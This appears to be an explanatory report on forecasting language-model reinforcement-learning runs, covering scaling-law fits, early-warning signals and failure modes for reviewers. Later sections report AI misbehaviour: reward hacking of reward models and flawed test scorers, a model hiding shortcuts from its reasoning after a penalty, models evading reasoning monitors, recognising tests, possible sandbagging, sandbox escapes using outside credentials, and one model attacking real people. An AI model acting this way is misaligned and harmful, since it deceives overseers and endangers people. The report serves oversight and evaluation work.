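Before the run, engineers set aside a random sample of the training problems for testing. Problems similar to the training material give the smoothest curve, but they may not cover the abilities that most concern reviewers.

During the run, software scores checkpoints on these problems at fixed intervals. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, as in Khatri and colleagues' study, chance variation in the answers gives each score a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points. With 16 attempts at each of the 30 problems in an AIME competition, the standard error could reach 2.3 points. The choice of problems also adds error, but every checkpoint is tested on the same problems, so this mostly shifts the whole curve up or down. In that study's standard set-up, testing adds about a fifth to the number of answers the model writes.

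Next, the engineers drop the earliest scores. Khatri and colleagues found that the score rose quickly and almost in a straight line during roughly the first pass through the training problems, then settled into a different and more predictable curve. As a rule of thumb, they usually ignore the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is about 19 hours on the 80 GPUs they normally used. The method therefore gives no warning about the first day, when the score may be rising fastest.

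A program then fits the curve by trying many combinations of values and keeping the one with the smallest total squared distance from the measured scores. The engineers estimate how much the result would vary if they repeated the run. They extend the curve to the planned end of the run and record the forecast and its margin of error before the next scores arrive. They then compare each new score with the forecast. If several scores in a row fall outside the margin, they refit the curve or look for a fault.

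### The two laws

Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation used so far, and R(C) is the score at that point. R₀ is the score before training and A is the ceiling, so A − R₀ is the most the run can gain. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half that gain. B sets how steeply the score climbs. With B = 1.5, each doubling of computation multiplies the ratio of the gain made so far to the gain remaining by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

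The invented run follows this formula with R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.80, B = 1.5 and C_mid = 40,000 accelerator-hours. On day 10, C is 120,000, so (C_mid / C)^B is (1/3)^1.5, or 0.19. The model has therefore made 1/(1 + 0.19), or 84%, of its possible gain of 60 points, which adds 50 points and brings its score to 70%. At C_mid the score is halfway between 20% and 80%, so the model passes the contractors' score of 50% after 40,000 accelerator-hours.

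The other law is the straight line from OpenAI's and Meta's charts, which has no ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

As before, b is the gain for each tenfold increase in computation. C_ref is the computation at which the line passes through the starting score. The line through the invented run's scores on days 1 and 3 has a b of 40 points and a C_ref of about 7,400 accelerator-hours.

Cheng and colleagues derived both laws from their mathematical model of how RL changes a language model's choice of strategies. In that derivation, the upper bound on each law's error is roughly proportional to the square of the range of progress it covers, so halving the range cuts the bound to about a quarter. Either law can therefore easily fit a narrow range of early scores.

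### What three days of scores can settle

The table extends three curves from the first three days of the invented run. The first is the true sigmoid, the second is a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% instead (B = 1.36 and C_mid = 57,600), and the third is the straight line. All three match the scores on days 1 and 3.

| Day | Sigmoid, ceiling 80% | Sigmoid, ceiling 100% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
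| 2 | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| 3 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 5 | 59% | 61% | 57% |
| 7 | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| 10 | 70% | 78% | 69% |
| 20 | 76% | 90% | 81% |
| 40 | 79% | 96% | 93% |

The straight line predicts 69% for day 10, close to the true 70%, but that accuracy is a poor reason to trust its later predictions. It predicts 93% for day 40, when the true curve is at 79%, and more than 100% after about two months.

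Choosing the sigmoid does not determine the ceiling either. On day 2 the two sigmoids differ by only 0.4 points, about the chance error in a single well-measured score. They are two points apart by day 5 and nearly five by day 7, so later scores would soon show which was closer. But a reviewer who had to decide on day 3 could not tell a run that levels off at 80% from one that goes on to pass the champion.

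Rearranging the sigmoid gives the computation needed to reach any baseline R*:

C = C_mid · ((R* − R₀) / (A − R*))^(1/B)

For the specialist's 68%, the fraction is 0.48/0.12, or 4. Raising 4 to the power 1/1.5 gives 2.52, so the model passes the specialist after about 101,000 accelerator-hours, on day 8.4. For the champion's 90%, the denominator is negative, so the curve never reaches that level.

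This crossing time is sensitive to small errors in the ceiling. With everything else the same, the model would pass the specialist on day 7.6 if the ceiling were 82% instead of 80%, and on day 9.5 if it were 78%. It would still pass the contractors between day 3.2 and day 3.5, because 50% is far below any of these ceilings. With the second sigmoid in the table, the model would pass the specialist on day 6.5 and the champion on day 20.

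### ScaleRL's forecasts

In a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues used the sigmoid to choose the parts of a training recipe they call ScaleRL. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems. In one series, each run used 16,000 GPU-hours, or a little over eight days on 80 GPUs. They fitted the curve to the first half of each run and extended it over the second half, where the scores stayed close to it.

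For the longest run, the sigmoid fitted to scores from between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 64.5%. The run then continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, and its scores followed the extended curve. The choice of scores had little effect on the ceiling. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours left it at 64.5%, and fitting the entire run gave 65.5%.

A power law, the curve researchers usually fit to pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same scores from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours, the predicted ceiling dropped to 74%. The prediction was accurate only when the researchers fitted the curve to scores from late in the run, by which time a forecast is of little use.

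Khatri and colleagues ran the same recipe three times to see how much chance affects the ceiling. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 1.5 points in either direction, so they adopted a margin of 2 points. This margin covers variation between repeated runs of one recipe on one kind of problem, but not the error from extending the wrong curve, which is several times larger in the invented example.

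These tests also came late in the runs. The fitted values for the longest run (a C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a B of 1.7) imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway point, at 50,000 GPU-hours, and that the second half added only about another 5%. With the values fitted to the standard recipe, a 16,000 GPU-hour run had made about 90% of its gain by halfway. The close match is good evidence that the recipe stays stable and that the sigmoid levels off in the right place, but much weaker evidence that anyone can forecast a run from its steep early part. The invented run would not reach 90% of its gain until day 14, four days after it ends.

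A forecast also applies only to the training recipe that produced the scores. When the researchers let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, C_mid rose from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, and the ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%. The run with longer answers scored lower at first but higher by the end. Larger batches had a similar effect. Engineers who change such a setting partway through a run, as DeepSeek did when it doubled R1-Zero's answer limit, need to fit a new curve to the scores from that point on.

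Each subject also needs its own curve. In a run that mixed maths and code, the ceilings were similar (59.5% for maths and 61.5% for code), but the code score climbed much more gradually, with a B of 1.09 against 2.05 for maths. The method also depends on the run staying stable, and some older recipes in the study became unstable after 3,500 to 6,000 GPU-hours.

### Forecasts for other subjects

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on problems like those in the training material. Cheng and colleagues tried a harder prediction in October 2026, using their two runs of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, one trained on maths alone and the other on maths and code. They fitted both laws to the scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. They tested the checkpoints on MATH-500, two years of AIME, a coding test called LiveCodeBench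 and a planning test called ACPBench.

The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of the five tests, but less accurate for coding and planning. Because the average was smoother than some of the individual scores, reviewers who forecast only an average could miss a large error on the ability they care about.

Which law gave better forecasts depended on the run. The maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added code began to level off, so the sigmoid gave better forecasts for MATH-500, AIME, planning and the average, while the straight line increasingly overshot. The two runs started from the same base model and used the same algorithm, and both laws had fitted the scores up to step 200 about equally well. Reviewers therefore can't choose between the laws by how well they fit past scores. It is safer to extend both and treat the gap between them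 as part of the uncertainty.

The slope also differed between the two runs. On AIME 2024, the maths-only run gained about 13 points for each tenfold increase in computation, and the run with added code gained about 22. Ord's figure for OpenAI's models, 15 to 17 points, falls between them. If adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data can change the slope that much, a slope taken from another company's model is at best a rough first guess.

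Cheng and colleagues warn against treating a fitted ceiling as the run's true limit. After 200 steps, their two runs scored 87.4% and 88.3% on MATH-500, but the fitted ceilings were 100% and 90%. For the maths-only run on the coding test, the fit gave a ceiling of 100% and a C_mid of more than a million GPU-hours, far more than they had run. When C_mid lies well past the last measured score, the fitted ceiling is a poor guide to the run's limit because the measurements stop before the curve bends.

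### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Small models are cheap to train, so a developer can finish several small runs before starting a large one. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tests whether the small runs can predict the large one. Its law describes the error instead of the score:

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

L is the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong, N is the number of weights and C is the computation. E(N) sets the overall level of the error for a model of that size, and k(N) sets how fast the error falls. If k were 0.1, for example, ten times as much computation would multiply the error by 10^−0.1, cutting it by about a fifth. The speed depends on size through

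k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where K_max is the limit for very large models and N₀ is the size at which k reaches half that limit.

The version published in July 2026 extends the experiments to a model with 72 billion weights. The researchers fitted the law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and used it to predict how quickly the 72-billion-weight model would improve. The prediction closely matched the actual run. They also forecast the later part of individual runs from their early steps. The same equations fitted a second model family, Meta's Llama 3, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion weights.

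The advantage of larger models grew little beyond 32 billion weights. At first, the 32-billion-weight model was ahead of the 72-billion-weight one with the same amount of computation, because it could take more training steps.

Like the straight line, this law has no ceiling below 100%, which seems to conflict with the run that Khatri and colleagues saw level off near 65%. Both results can be right if the runs in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* were still climbing steeply when they ended, and the paper does describe its scores as rising rapidly. The law could then reliably predict how fast a larger model will improve, but not where its score will level off. Even without a ceiling, the law can predict too low a score. If it is drawn through days 1 and 3 of the invented run, it gives 63% for day 10, which is seven points below that run's score.

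### Forecasts made before the run starts

All of these methods need at least some RL scores, either from the run itself or from smaller runs. Shen and colleagues asked how much can be predicted about RL from the base model alone.

The researchers used chess because it let them vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) without much compute. They pretrained language models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and then trained them by RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move in a puzzle's solution. The main experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20 million to 680 million weights.

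Pretraining loss, measured on games held out of the training data, strongly predicted the score after RL. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in exactly the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Among models given the same amount of RL computation, its absolute value rose from 0.93 with little RL to 0.99 with the most. Loss was a less accurate predictor of the models' scores just before RL began.

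The amount of pretraining also affected the speed of the rise. Models that had seen more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL computation, with a correlation of 0.84 between that gain and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Shen and colleagues combined the two findings in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is now the pretraining loss, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL computation. The function f gives the score at a fixed reference amount of RL, C_ref, and g gives the slope. The researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it well from the others. They used a straight line because most of their runs were too short to show a ceiling, so the formula can't predict where a run will level off.

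The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion weights. The researchers took 14 checkpoints from its pretraining on mostly mathematical text, saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and trained each by RL on maths problems. The checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster. This is early evidence from one small model. The chess formula also worked less well on easy puzzles, where the stronger models were already close to the top score.

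If the pattern holds for larger models, a new base model will cross the human baseline sooner in RL, because it should start closer to the baseline and climb faster. A review schedule based on the previous model's RL run would then be too slow, even if the RL recipe had not changed.

### Using a sibling model to predict which problems will improve

Reviewers sometimes care less about the average than about particular problems, such as a few tasks that would show a dangerous skill. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested whether a sibling model (another model trained from the same base) reveals which problems a new run will improve.

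The study covered 18 models trained from two base models of 1.5 billion weights each, eight from one and ten from the other. Duan sampled answers to up to 1,532 competition maths problems and focused on those the base model solved less than about 10% of the time. The gain on each problem is the trained model's success rate minus the base model's.

Mostly the same problems improved across sibling models. Duan estimated that a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the siblings' average gains. The improvements depended heavily on the base model. On problems that both base models could sometimes solve, the average gains from the two bases had a correlation of only 0.25, so a sibling is useful for prediction only if it comes from the same base.

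| Predictor of a new run's gains | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| One sibling | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| A larger model's success rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Best single measurement of the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| All measurements available before training, combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The correlations in the first row are somewhat too high because both gains were measured from the same samples of the base model. If the base model scored low on a problem by chance, both the sibling and the new model appear to have gained more on it, so their gains look more alike than they are. When Duan used separate samples of the base model for each gain, the sibling's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. The correlations for the larger model's success rate were still lower, at 0.28 and 0.21.

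A correlation of 0.37 helps to rank problems but is too weak to predict the outcome on any one of them. Averaging over more siblings raised the correlation on the first base model from 0.54 with one sibling to 0.66 with four, but using seven barely changed it. These figures are not corrected for shared samples, and they include closely related siblings, which the table leaves out. Duan recommends testing the base model and one sibling with a few dozen attempts per problem, then ranking the problems by the sibling's gain. The ranking does not show when in the run each problem will improve, and it requires a base model that someone has already trained further.

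### Signals from inside the training process

Besides test scores, training software can record how large the weights are, how much they change and how consistently successive batches push them in the same direction. If these measurements, called telemetry, showed where a run was heading before the scores did, forecasts could start earlier. Two studies from 2026 tested this on small image classifiers.

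Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained 23,788 models for up to 15 epochs (passes through the training data) each. They varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. A statistical model used the settings and measurements from the first five epochs to predict the final accuracy of runs that were not used to fit it, and it explained 92% to 99% of the variation. For the one type of network they describe in detail, a single epoch was enough to explain about 94%.

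Most of that success came from ordinary information such as loss and accuracy. Naik and colleagues found that adding telemetry to these two measures raised the share of variation explained by between 0.5 and 6 percentage points. In the same network, adding the training settings nearly halved the average error. The predictions were furthest off for runs that looked moderately good for five epochs and then stalled or collapsed.

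Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, took saved checkpoints from nine collections of image classifiers and calculated simple statistics of each checkpoint's weights, such as their average and spread. They then simulated a developer who trains many models at once and repeatedly stops the ones that seem least promising.

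In the three most varied collections, stopping the models with the lowest current accuracy left a best survivor 6.4 points below the best model in the original group. Ranking the models by a forecast of final accuracy, based only on past accuracy and loss, cut the shortfall to 0.5 points. Adding the weight statistics cut it to 0.2 points, so most of the improvement again came from the accuracy and loss history. Städeli and colleagues also note that in some collections the models differed mainly in width, so the weight statistics may partly have reflected each model's design instead of how well its training was going.

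Neither study included a language model or reinforcement learning. The runs were short enough for the researchers to complete hundreds or thousands of them and train their predictors on the results. A developer can't do that with runs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Predictors trained on small runs may not transfer to large ones. When Naik and colleagues applied a predictor trained on runs with one set of images to runs with another, using the same type of network, its average error rose from about 4 percentage points to 31. It still ranked the runs moderately well, so telemetry may be more useful for spotting an unusually weak or strong run than for predicting its final score.

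## How early readings mislead

The forecasts described so far assume that training will keep working as it has and that the score will keep measuring the same thing. Both assumptions have failed in published runs, sometimes while the curve looked normal.

### The early leader can finish behind

Engineers often try several versions of a run and keep whichever is ahead after a few days. They can pick the wrong one this way, because Khatri and colleagues found that runs with longer answer limits or larger batches improved more slowly at first but finished higher. According to the fitted curves, a run with a 14,000-token answer limit had made 93% of its eventual gain after 10,000 GPU-hours, while a run with a 32,000-token limit had made only 44%. If both started with a score of 30%, their scores at that point would be 59% and 45%. The run with the longer limit would not take the lead until about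 35,000 GPU-hours, or about 18 days on 80 GPUs.

Increasing the number of episodes per step from 768 to 2,048 slowed the early rise by about as much. Either change makes each step use more computation, so the run completes fewer steps in its first days.

Small batches caused another problem. Those runs kept improving on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems after they had stopped improving on outside tests, so reviewers should ask for at least one test from a different source. A slow start also shouldn't reassure them much. If engineers have raised the batch size or the answer limit, a run that trails the previous one on day 5 may still finish well ahead of it.

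### A flat line can end in a jump

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion weights on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured marks on their tapes. They invented a programming syntax for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, the base model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each.

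Training with a pass/fail reward produced no improvement, because every attempt failed. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 fully correct. They then switched back to the pass/fail reward, starting from a checkpoint of that training. The model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its score rose sharply to nearly 100%.

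A reviewer who checked the run at step 400 of that last stage would have had good reason to judge it a failure. The base model's pass@128 of zero would also have suggested that the model couldn't learn the skill.

Some jumps come largely from the metric. Suppose a task has many steps, and one mistake anywhere means failure. If the model gets each step right independently with the same probability, its scores on a short and a long task are:

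| Reliability per step | 5-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

The long task seems to go from hopeless to nearly solved, although the underlying skill improved gradually. Partial credit or log-odds would reveal some of this progress. In log-odds, a rise from 0.01% to 1% is as large as a rise from 1% to 50%, about 800 Elo points, but on an ordinary chart it looks flat. The metric probably doesn't explain the whole jump on the Manufactoria puzzles, since the partial-credit score had levelled off well before it. Sun and colleagues think the model discovered the key strategy when the jump occurred.

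The table also shows how a model can keep learning when none of its scores move much. Between 99% and 99.9% reliability, the score on the short task has almost no room to rise, but the score on the long one rises 34 points. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a simplified model trained on tasks of mixed length. When the gaps in difficulty are large, the model earns almost no reward on the longer tasks for a long time, then improves on them within a few iterations. Meanwhile, training on the shorter tasks keeps strengthening the features that the longer ones need, long after scores on the shorter tasks have levelled off.

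Other plateaus are real. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions by searching and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. Its score climbed until about step 2,000, then stalled below that of a smaller published model. The paper's explanation is that the reward gave no guidance on when to search again or how to improve a poor query, and that fewer and fewer groups of attempts had mixed results.

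To tell the two kinds of plateau apart, reviewers can pick a few of the most important hard tasks and have the model attempt them thousands of times at each checkpoint. If the success rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the model is still learning. If no attempt succeeds, a jump is still possible, so tests for a dangerous skill should continue until the run ends.

### Jumps in how the model writes

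DeepSeek looked for signs of reflection in R1-Zero's reasoning by counting ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, their combined count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that the model learns different forms of reflection at particular stages.

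The increase may have another cause. Engineers doubled the answer limit around the same time, at step 8,200, and longer answers contain more words of every kind, including the ones counted here. A count per thousand tokens would show whether the model had become more reflective or was only writing longer answers.

Answer length is a poor measure of progress. Answers became shorter partway through Meta's Muse Spark run, but the model had not lost ability. When a measure like this changes suddenly, reviewers should first check the engineers' log for a change of settings.

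### The score rises while the work gets worse

In one DeepSeek run, the reward came from a reward model trained to score helpfulness. Over about 700 steps the reward climbed steadily, while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The model had learned to write responses that the reward model scored highly, and its reasoning got worse. Judged by the reward alone, the run would have looked like a success. DeepSeek noticed the problem because it was also tracking Codeforces performance, which played no part in the reward.

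Programs that check answers make mistakes too. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out when such mistakes only slow learning and when they reverse it. The result depends on

J = TPR − FPR

where TPR is the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If J is positive, the model still learns, only more slowly. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. The researchers added artificial errors to the scoring of programming tasks, and learning turned into decline at J = 0, as predicted.

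Suppose a badly written set of tests accepts 60% of correct programs and 70% of wrong ones, so J, the first rate minus the second, is −0.1. If the share of the model's programs that are correct falls from half to none, the measured score rises from 65% to 70%.

Scoring errors added artificially in an experiment occur at a fixed rate. In reward hacking, however, the model learns to give the particular wrong answers that the scorer accepts, so the scorer's false positive rate (FPR) can grow during the run. A scorer that engineers checked on day 1 may be much less reliable by day 8. Reviewers can recalculate J, the true positive rate minus the FPR, from a few hundred recent answers. They can use stricter tests or human graders to establish which answers are correct, although human graders also make errors.

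The danger is greater when the model scores its own answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models this kind of training and finds that the outcome depends on the number of problems. Above a threshold, the model ends up giving every problem the same answer, so its self-assessed reward rises to the maximum while its accuracy falls to the level of guessing. With fewer problems, the same algorithm and settings just make the model more consistent on each problem.

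Near the threshold between success and collapse, identical runs can succeed or collapse by chance, and the outcome is settled early. A small pilot may therefore succeed when the full run, with more problems, would collapse. Reviewers can detect a collapse with little extra work by including some problems with known answers and checking whether the model is giving the same answer to unrelated problems.

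### Runs that become unstable

RL makes a model's choice of tokens more predictable. If its attempts at a problem become too similar, there are more groups in which every attempt gets the same score, and learning slows. On a chart this looks like an ordinary plateau, except that pass@16 falls towards pass@1.

Researchers often measure the variety with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Khatri and colleagues found entropy to be an unreliable predictor of performance, although some researchers have proposed using it as one. Entropy fell in all their runs, and it followed almost the same path with batches of 768 and 2,048 episodes, even though the larger batches gave much better results on outside tests. The share of groups with mixed results is a more direct indicator.

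A numerical mismatch between the program that generates answers and the one that updates the weights is harder to spot. Even with the same weights, the two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities. If the first gives 1% and the second 1.1%, the update treats the token as though training had already made it 10% more likely. That uses up half of the 20% rise that a common clipping setting allows.

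These errors can build up into the sudden collapses that Microsoft saw with MAI-Thinking-1. They can also limit a run without any visible fault. In one of Khatri and colleagues' recipes, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the projected ceiling from 52% to 61%. Without the fix, reviewers would have seen a normal-looking curve level off at 52% and might have taken that for the model's limit. In the team's finished recipe, the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model but helped a larger one, so a small pilot may not reveal the problem. Engineers can measure the errors directly by comparing the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens.

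The share of answers that hit the length limit is a clearer warning sign. With 768 episodes a step, training usually became unstable once this share reached 10–15%, with scores falling and not recovering until engineers stepped in. In stable runs of the same size, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. The study's first recipe broke down in less than two days, so a run could still fail after a day and a half of rising scores.

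Training software can track this share at every step and alert people when it climbs. They should then stop relying on the old forecast and find out how engineers plan to recover. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, some unstable runs with the smaller model recovered after a restart from an earlier checkpoint, but the larger model kept failing.

### Google's misplaced penalty

Two checkpoints can reach the same pass rate by different means. Reviewers often read a model's written reasoning to find out how the model works, but training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

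*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more honest in its work. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

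Reviewers should count the model's shortcuts from the record of what it did, such as the files it changed or the tests it edited, and then check how many appear in its reasoning. They should also ask whether any reward or penalty depends on the reasoning text. A length penalty like Muse Spark's leaves reviewers with less reasoning to read, even though it doesn't target shortcuts.

The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes from Google's safety report that the finished model can often evade monitors that read its reasoning, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. If the same holds for checkpoints, their reasoning on hard problems is better evidence than their reasoning on easy ones. Even reasoning on hard problems may become less reliable evidence over time. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before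 release, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined a checkpoint of Meta's Muse Spark from shortly before launch and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. The model often identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated. Meta's follow-up found early signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, none of them about dangerous capabilities, and Meta went ahead with the release.

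Later models recognise tests very often. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model can consider this without acting on it. In Anthropic's own audits, an automated judge connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how large the effect on behaviour is, or even its direction.

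An improvement on a safety test is hard to interpret if the model may have recognised the test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did. It may have become much safer, better at recognising tests, or both.

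Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model can recognise the test. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a checkpoint would misbehave in real use. A sound model always passes their test. A badly behaved model passes 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test and always passes when it does. If it never recognises the test, a pass cuts the reviewers' estimate from 20% to about 5%. If it recognises the test half the time, the estimate falls only to 13%. If it recognises the test 96% of the time, the estimate stays above 19%, so a pass is almost no evidence. This calculation assumes the worst case, because real models don't always behave better when they suspect a test.

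Bad behaviour remains strong evidence of a fault in the model. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

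Capability scores can be too low for a similar reason. A model that recognises a test of a dangerous skill could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks a model could do this on a person's instructions or by its own choice. A checkpoint that scores below the human baseline may therefore already be more capable than that baseline. Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal transcripts to make them harder to recognise, but it doesn't think realism alone is enough.

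Reviewers who compare checkpoints need to measure at each one how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the model in the invented run misbehaves in 20% of test scenarios on day 2 and 5% on day 8. It never mentions being tested on day 2, but on day 8 it does so in three-quarters of the scenarios. It behaves perfectly in those and still misbehaves in 20% of the rest. The apparent improvement would probably come from recognising tests. This comparison can miss suspicions that the model doesn't write down, so Anthropic's audits also look for them in models' internal activity.

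## How slow feedback limits learning in open-ended work

In most of the runs described so far, the model received a reliable score within minutes of finishing an attempt. Open-ended work rarely allows this because it has no fixed rules or automatic score, and people may need months to find out whether an attempt succeeded.

### What made the fast runs fast

The fastest runs had five conditions in common. Work outside games and maths offers only rough substitutes for them:

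| Condition | Business | Research | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Customers, competitors and laws change | Nobody knows beforehand which method will work | Materials vary and machines wear out |
| Automatic scoring | Profit depends on many decisions and on luck | Other researchers may need years to confirm a result | Sensors measure some results, but people have to inspect others |
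| Cheap simulation | Simulated customers behave differently from real ones | Some experiments run on a computer, but cells and patients set their own pace | Simulators only approximate friction and contact |
| Unlimited tasks | A company launches few products a year | Good research questions are scarce | Every attempt uses time, space and materials |
| Difficulty that keeps pace with the learner | Problems arrive in no useful order | Important problems are often far too hard | Engineers have to build each harder version |

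Missing even one condition can slow a training run. OpenAI Five had an exact simulator and an automatic score, but it needed 180 days of training, partly because its games were long.

### The time between updates

DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 69 seconds per training step. If every step had to wait for an eight-hour task to finish, 10,000 steps would take about nine years, and even a short run of 200 steps would take 67 days.

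The nine-year estimate is too high for DeepSeek's recipe, which took 16 training steps on each round of 8,192 attempts. By the figures in *DeepSeek-R1*, the whole run needed only 650 rounds. At eight hours a round, the run would take about 217 days, or 26 times as long as it really did.

Suppose each round in the invented ten-day run took 18 minutes, like R1-Zero's. The model passes the contractors after 3.3 days, or 264 rounds. If each round took eight hours and taught the model as much, it would pass them after 88 days. By day 10 it would have completed only 30 rounds and would score about 22%, barely above its starting score of 20%.

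More machines can shorten a round by running its attempts in parallel. Running 512 eight-hour attempts one after another would take 170 days, while 512 copies of the model could finish them in eight hours. AlphaGo Zero played about 1,500 games at once for the same reason. But the next round can't start early, even with more machines, because it needs the weights this one produces.

Developers can still get more out of each round by making it larger. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a run in which the Chinese company Xiaomi used about 25,000 attempts per step, nearly 50 times as many as R1-Zero. Attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. The larger of Xiaomi's two models improved from 58.4% to 72.6% on DeepSWE, or about 110 Elo points, after RL that cost $2.6 million. A chart of training interruptions covers only 30 steps. But larger rounds bring diminishing returns, as OpenAI found with Dota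 2.

Extra attempts at the same task can lengthen the wait, because methods like DeepSeek's can't compare all the attempts in a group until the slowest one finishes. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models from Alibaba to build whole software projects from written descriptions. With the smaller model, an attempt took 1.9 hours on average, but the slowest of each group of 16 took 3.0 hours.

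A task that takes a person eight hours may take a model much less time. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trained coding agents, the average attempt took about 15 minutes. A faster model would shorten attempts further, but it wouldn't make a crop grow faster or a customer decide sooner whether to renew an annual contract.

### Training while attempts are still running

In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating attempts while others update the weights. Khatri and colleagues used a version that sends each new set of weights to the generating machines immediately, even if they are halfway through an answer. The machines doing the updates pause if they get too many steps ahead, and a limit of eight steps worked best.

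Two projects roughly halved the time per training step by not waiting for every attempt to finish. *LEGO-RL* estimates 1.0 hours a step, compared with 1.9 with waiting, after correcting for a difference in computing speed. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trained a model to do machine-learning engineering, the average step fell from 97 minutes to 51.

Asynchronous training can also be slower. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using the same number of GPUs to train Alibaba's largest model for 48 steps:

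| Use of the GPUs | Total time | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| All generate attempts, then all update the weights | 91.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| A fixed share does each job (asynchronous) | 134.6 hours | 2.8 hours |
| GPUs switch jobs as the work requires | 75.4 hours | 1.6 hours |

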